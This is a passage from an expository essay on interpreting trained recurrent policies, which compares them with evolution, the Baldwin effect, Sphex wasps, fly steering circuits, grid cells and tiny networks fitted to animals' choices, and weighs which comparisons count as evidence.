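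Li and colleagues suggest that the loops also help explain why recurrent policies cope well with new situations. Their evidence for this is weaker, since they mainly compare trained networks with random ones, which can't do the tasks. They studied only tasks with repeated attempts and acknowledge that policies for continuous tasks may settle into other patterns.

### Two descriptions of the same agent

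For these policies, the dynamical and representational descriptions are complementary, and neither can be derived from the other. The dynamical description explains why the activations keep returning to the same loop after a disturbance. The representational description identifies the route that the loop stands for, so a researcher can predict what should happen if that loop is replaced with another.

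The descriptions compete when they predict different behaviour. If Beer's agent represents width and compares it with a limit, it should avoid every sufficiently wide object. It does not avoid some of them, and the dynamical account predicted these exceptions, so that account explains this agent better. This result covers only one agent and one proposed representation. Beer notes that nobody has yet studied a large set of successful agents to see whether they solve the task in the same way.

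A more flexible representation could still exist in his agent. A researcher could train a probe to read the object's shape from the interneurons' recent activity and check that it outperformed a probe trained on the current sensor readings. The researcher could then edit the activity the first probe relied on. If the same edit turned catches into avoidance at every height, it would be reasonable to say that the network represented the shape. If the edit's effect reversed between heights of 75 and 50, "circle" would not accurately describe what the edited activity represented.

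The agent's position relative to the object depends on how it has responded so far, and that position affects what it senses next. Some information from earlier sweeps may therefore be stored in the agent's position rather than in its neurons, and even a careful probe of the network might miss it.

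## Comparisons with biological adaptation and learning

Beer used evolution to build an agent. Other researchers use evolution and animals as evidence about trained networks, or trained networks as evidence about animals. These comparisons match parts of one system to parts of another, then apply a conclusion about the first system to the second. They fail if the conclusion depends on parts that do not correspond.

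### Evolution as a kind of learning

Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, propose that learning theory can explain how evolution produces apparently intelligent designs. Genes turn one another on and off, and the strengths of these connections correspond to the weights of a neural network, while fitness corresponds to reward. The slogan "gene networks evolve like neural networks learn" appears in the World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016).

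Part of the parallel between natural selection and learning is exact, because Bayes' rule has the same form as the equation for selection. A type with share p of a population and fitness w has a share of pw/w̄ in the next generation, where w̄ is the average fitness. In Bayes' rule, p is the prior probability of a hypothesis and w is the probability of the data under that hypothesis. If two types are equally common and one leaves three times as many offspring as the other, its share rises to 75 per cent. The same calculation applies when two hypotheses are equally likely and one makes the data three times as probable as the other does.

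A standard equation by the population geneticist Russell Lande comes closer to how researchers train networks. Under certain assumptions, the average values of a set of traits change by

Δz̄ = G ∇ln w̄,

where ∇ln w̄ is the direction in which small changes would raise the logarithm of average fitness fastest. Gradient methods also move a network's weights in the direction of fastest improvement. The difference lies in G, which describes the available genetic variation. A trait that doesn't vary can't evolve, however useful a change would be.

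Evolution may also generalise to new environments, much as trained networks often handle new cases that share structure with old ones. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015), the conventional view is that natural selection can't produce adaptations for an environment that a population has not yet encountered. But if past environments always favoured legs of equal length, selection could favour genes that control both legs together, and later mutations would then change both at once. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris and colleagues, 2017) used learning theory to predict when this kind of generalisation should occur. Environmental noise and a fitness penalty for maintaining connections between genes should help, because similar pressures help networks generalise.

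The parallel is looser for ecosystems, which don't compete and reproduce as wholes, so nothing at that level corresponds to reward. Watson, Mills and colleagues accept this, and ask whether selection on individual organisms could still organise an ecosystem in predictable ways. *Evolution by natural induction* (Watson, Levin and Lewens, 2025) describes a mechanism that needs no selection. If a network's connections give way slightly under stress, and the network is occasionally disturbed, it can come to store and recall patterns much as a neural network does. How much biological adaptation arises this way is a separate question.

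If evolution learns in this formal sense, learning isn't enough for understanding, since hardly anyone would say that natural selection understands legs. The parallel gives no reason to credit a policy with understanding just because training improved it.

### How learning can guide selection

Organisms in an evolving population can also learn during their lifetimes. In 1896, James Mark Baldwin suggested that behaviour that each generation has to learn could gradually become innate, even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) tested this idea in a simulation.

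Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. There are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or about a million. Each connection has its own gene, which sets it correctly (type 1), sets it incorrectly (type 0) or leaves it to learning (type ?). The organism learns by trying random settings for its ? connections and stops if it finds the right combination.

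Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the numbers. There are 1,000 organisms, and at the start each gene is 1 with probability 0.25, 0 with probability 0.25 and ? with probability 0.5. An organism gets 1,000 guesses. If it succeeds on guess i, its fitness is

1 + 19 × (1000 − i)/1000.

An organism born with twenty 1s has a fitness of 20. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and any with a 0 can never succeed. Fitter organisms mate more often, and each child takes the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other.

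With q genes left to learning and no 0s, each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^q. The average fitness follows from the formula:

| Genes of type 1 | Genes left to learning | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 19.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |

Without learning, the values in the first three rows would all be 1, and selection could not favour an organism with 15 correct genes over one with 5. Learning turns the isolated peak into a slope, and Hinton and Nowlan compare the resulting search to looking for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

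Only about three organisms in the first generation had no 0s, but they and their descendants had more offspring than the others. After 50 generations the 0s had disappeared, and about 55 per cent of the genes were 1s and 45 per cent were ?s. An organism with that mixture has an average fitness of about 11.6, compared with about 1 for a population that can't learn. By then the simulation had produced only 50,000 organisms, a twentieth of the number of possible settings.

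The remaining ?s weaken the claim that learned behaviour becomes innate. Replacing the last five with 1s raises fitness by only 3 per cent, so selection favours the change only weakly. Harvey showed that genetic drift, random change in how common each gene variant is, explains why the last few settings are so slow to become innate. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, therefore object that the original runs showed only that selection favours the ability to learn.

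Each simulation ran until every organism had the same genes. In 16.7 per cent of runs, all 20 genes became 1s, after an average of 2,026 generations. Without learning, the estimated probability of this outcome was about 9 × 10⁻⁸, nearly two million times lower. That estimate is less certain because it comes from extending a curve fitted to populations that started with more 1s.

Hinton and Nowlan also reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem, and reasoned that mating would break up the right combination faster than it could spread. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, found a mistake in this reasoning. An organism with twenty 1s that mates with a random partner has a child with twenty 1s about once in 19 matings. But its fitness of 20 gives it about 20 matings, so it leaves 20/19,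 or 1.05, such children on average, and the combination spreads. Without learning, 14 of 100 runs that started with equal numbers of 1s and 0s succeeded within 150 generations.

These results are compatible, because the populations started with different proportions of 1s. Learning helps greatly when correct genes start out scarce, but Fontanari and Santos found that learning slightly gets in the way when nearly all genes start as 1s or 0s in equal numbers. Too much learning is also unhelpful, since an organism that can learn the answer very easily gains little from being born with it. Around 250 guesses, not 1,000, worked best for making the behaviour innate. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, likewise found that pattern-recognition networks evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning.

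The simulation shows that learning can guide selection even when no learned information passes to the genes. It is unclear whether this has mattered much in nature. Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme problem in which partial solutions are worthless, and Santos and colleagues knew of no clear empirical case of the effect.

### Pursuing fitness and pursuing reward

In a footnote, Hinton and Nowlan point out that their organisms have to recognise success to stop guessing, whereas an organism born with all the right connections does not need to recognise anything. They suggest that some innate features of today's organisms may once have been goals that their ancestors had to pursue. A behaviour that began as the pursuit of a goal could therefore become a fixed routine.

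The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued more generally that organisms carry out adaptations and do not pursue fitness itself. Our ancestors' taste for sugar helped them survive because sweet foods were nutritious and scarce. People still like sugar where it is plentiful and bad for them, and they eat it without considering how it will affect their number of descendants.

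Alex Turner made a parallel claim about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Selection corresponds to training, fitness to reward, and adaptations to whatever computations training has strengthened. The simplest training rule of this kind changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The reward only scales the change. Nothing in the rule requires the policy to represent reward or to choose actions for its sake.

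Turner's argument is clearly right about what training requires. In the corridor, policy A earns full reward in training by stepping right, and it contains nothing about reward. But the rule doesn't prevent a policy from pursuing reward. If a policy could predict what would be rewarded and acted on the prediction, training would strengthen that too. Some agents even receive reward as an input. Turner's argument mainly removes the assumption that a policy must pursue reward, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given policy does.

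A common objection to the biological parallel is that natural selection and gradient descent act on different things. Selection shapes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns from experience, whereas gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. On this view, the genome corresponds to the network's design and training algorithm, and a trained policy corresponds to what a brain has learned during its life. People's indifference to fitness would be weak evidence about trained policies, because it might only reflect how hard it is for a genome to specify an abstract goal for a brain that learns mostly from experience.

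The objection is sound where the conclusion depends on how selection affects behaviour. It applies less to evolved agents such as Beer's, because his algorithm set the connection strengths directly and the agents learned nothing afterwards. It also doesn't affect the modest claim that competent behaviour can come from a process that maximises something the agent doesn't pursue. The CoinRun agents support that claim without any evidence from biology. We can't estimate from biology how often this happens in trained networks.

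### The wasp that repeats itself

The standard illustration of competence without understanding is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, brings it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to inspect the burrow, before dragging the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. According to the usual version, this happened forty times in a row. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Daniel Dennett used the story for some thirty years.

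The story of the Sphex wasp is meant to show that one small change can expose a mindless mechanism behind apparently sensible behaviour. In the comparison with trained policies, the wasp's burrow routine corresponds to skilful behaviour in training, and moving the cricket corresponds to a distribution shift. However, Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to its source and found that the observations had been mixed from the start.

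Henri Fabre, who first reported the experiment in 1879, repeated it forty times on one wasp. In another colony of the same species, however, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on several days, and she stopped making the extra visit after four to seven repetitions. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose 1963 account became the standard one, seems to have taken the story from a book that described the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but he left that result out.

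Later experiments had similar results. One species of a related genus repeated the routine up to twenty times before breaking off, and another only three or four times. In the largest study Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to up to 15 positions. Twelve repeated the visit every time. Ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in, five stopped looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

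The wasp's repeated inspection of its burrow may also be less pointless than it looks. Some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, and would need another way to turn if they skipped it. Parasites are often nearby, so a fresh inspection is worthwhile. Brockmann thought that going in first was almost certainly useful because prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Similarly, the Sokoban network's seemingly pointless walks in a circle give it time to compute.

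None of this shows that the wasps understand what they are doing, because a response that weakens slightly with each repetition would also end the loop after a few trials. Gerard Baerends found better evidence that wasps use stored information. He studied wasps that look after several nests at once and inspect each nest before bringing food. Baerends changed the number of caterpillars a wasp would find during an inspection. The number she found on that one visit affected how much food she brought for the rest of the day, and even the next day. A wasp can therefore repeat one step rigidly and still adjust another according to what she remembers.

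Keijzer suggests two reasons for the story's popularity. Writers can use it to argue either that human minds differ deeply from insect minds or that they don't. It may also appeal to people's automatic tendency to sort things into agents and non-agents. Either way, people who test networks should be careful about drawing conclusions from a single striking failure, especially if nobody reports how often it occurs.

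### What small insect circuits explain

Recent work on fruit flies offers a better comparison, because researchers can examine the circuits. A ring of neurons in the fly's brain tracks which way the fly is facing. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identified other neurons whose activity tracks the direction in which the fly is trying to go. A third group combines the two signals into a command to turn. When the researchers stimulated the goal neurons, the flies walked in the direction the researchers had chosen.

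This mechanism is close to policy B's comparison of two positions, and it passes the test of use. It seems to represent a goal direction, although the wasp story encourages the idea that a mechanism this simple can't represent anything.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 125,000 neurons using a map of the fly brain's wiring and a very simple model of each neuron. The simulation predicted which neurons respond to particular tastes and help to start feeding, and experiments confirmed most of these predictions. Wiring and simple units therefore explain a good deal of some short, direct behaviours. They have not yet explained anything like a wasp's memory of the state of several nests, and the simulation left out much of what changes an animal's behaviour over time, such as hunger.

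### Grid cells in trained navigators

Mammals use a different system to keep track of position. A grid cell in the entorhinal cortex is active at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018, two groups reported similar patterns in recurrent networks trained to work out their position from their own movements, a task called path integration. In one study, by Banino and colleagues, about a quarter of the units in one layer resembled grid cells.

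Here units correspond to neurons, and training on the task corresponds to whatever shaped the animal's brain. If very different systems develop the same unusual pattern, the task itself probably favours it. That would explain why mammals have grid cells and suggest that trained navigators represent space much as mammals do.

The argument depends on the pattern coming from the task and not from other design choices. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training over 11,000 networks with different settings. Most learned to track position well, but few developed lattices. Whether lattices appeared depended on details such as how the researchers encoded the positions the networks had to report. The networks that developed lattices typically had to reproduce the activity of artificial place cells whose responses had a particular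 shape, and the width of that shape influenced the spacing of the lattice.

Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked on the theory of these networks, replied that their theory predicts no lattice in many of the tested settings. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it implies that accurate path integration isn't enough to produce one. It is still disputed whether the extra conditions reflect real constraints on brains or were chosen because they give the desired result. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, still repeat the original claim that training can produce grid-like activity without anyone imposing it by hand. That is true of the units themselves, but the training target can largely determine the pattern that emerges.

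Hawes and Nolan used a more reliable way to study such a network in their own experiments. They trained agents to run along a track and stop in an unmarked reward zone, using only their speed to judge how far they had gone. Two combinations of unit activations tracked the agent's position. The agent never stopped when the researchers fixed these at values for places far from the reward zone, and it stopped everywhere on the track when they fixed them at values for the zone itself.

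The mechanism involved more than these two quantities. Hawes and Nolan rebuilt the network's connections from their strongest components. At familiar speeds, the network earned over 75 per cent of the rewards with five components, but needed at least 224 to earn over 99 per cent. The weaker components corrected errors in the position estimate and mattered more at unfamiliar speeds. Comparing only the main pattern with brain recordings would have missed their role, even if the two matched closely.

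### Tiny networks fitted to animals' choices

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Ji-An, Benna and Mattar trained networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people, rather than to perform a task well, as is usual in such comparisons. In six reward-learning tasks, networks with one to four units often predicted choices better than the standard models from psychology, and about as well as much larger networks.

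Such small networks are easy to inspect. If a network has only one unit, a researcher can plot how every combination of choice and reward changes the unit's value, and read off the strategy the network has learned. The units correspond to the quantities an animal keeps track of, so the result suggests a few quantities are enough to explain the animal's choices in these tasks.

Different mechanisms can produce the same choices. Suppose an animal stores one number v for an option and, after each reward r (1 or 0), moves v a fifth of the way towards r. Starting from 0, the rewards 1, 1, 0 take v to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.288. Another animal remembers the whole list of rewards and weights the latest by 0.2, the one before by 0.16, the one before that by 0.128, and so on. It also gets 0.288 and will always agree with the first animal. A one-unit network would fit both animals' choices perfectly,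 although the first keeps only a running estimate and the second remembers each reward.

A good fit shows how much of the past is needed to predict an animal's choices, but not how the brain stores it. The number of units also depends on the task, since an animal that chooses repeatedly between two levers has little chance to show more complicated behaviour. To find out which mechanism an animal uses, researchers would have to record or alter its neural activity. They could test the method on trained policies by comparing the strategy that a tiny network recovers from a policy's choices with the computation inside the policy.

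### Which comparisons count as evidence

A comparison is evidence about a trained policy only when someone has tested the shared feature in the policy itself. The sugar example gives us reason to suspect that a policy doesn't pursue its reward, but moving the coin tests that suspicion. Similarly, the fly's steering circuit gives us reason to look for separate signals for a policy's position and its goal, and grid cells give us reason to look for a lattice.

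Hinton and Nowlan's simulation proves that a mechanism is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. The wasp experiments and the tiny networks are direct evidence of how variable animal behaviour is and how well a few quantities can predict it. They supply only hypotheses about trained policies, and the popular one drawn from the wasp rests on an account of the experiments that omits most of the wasps.
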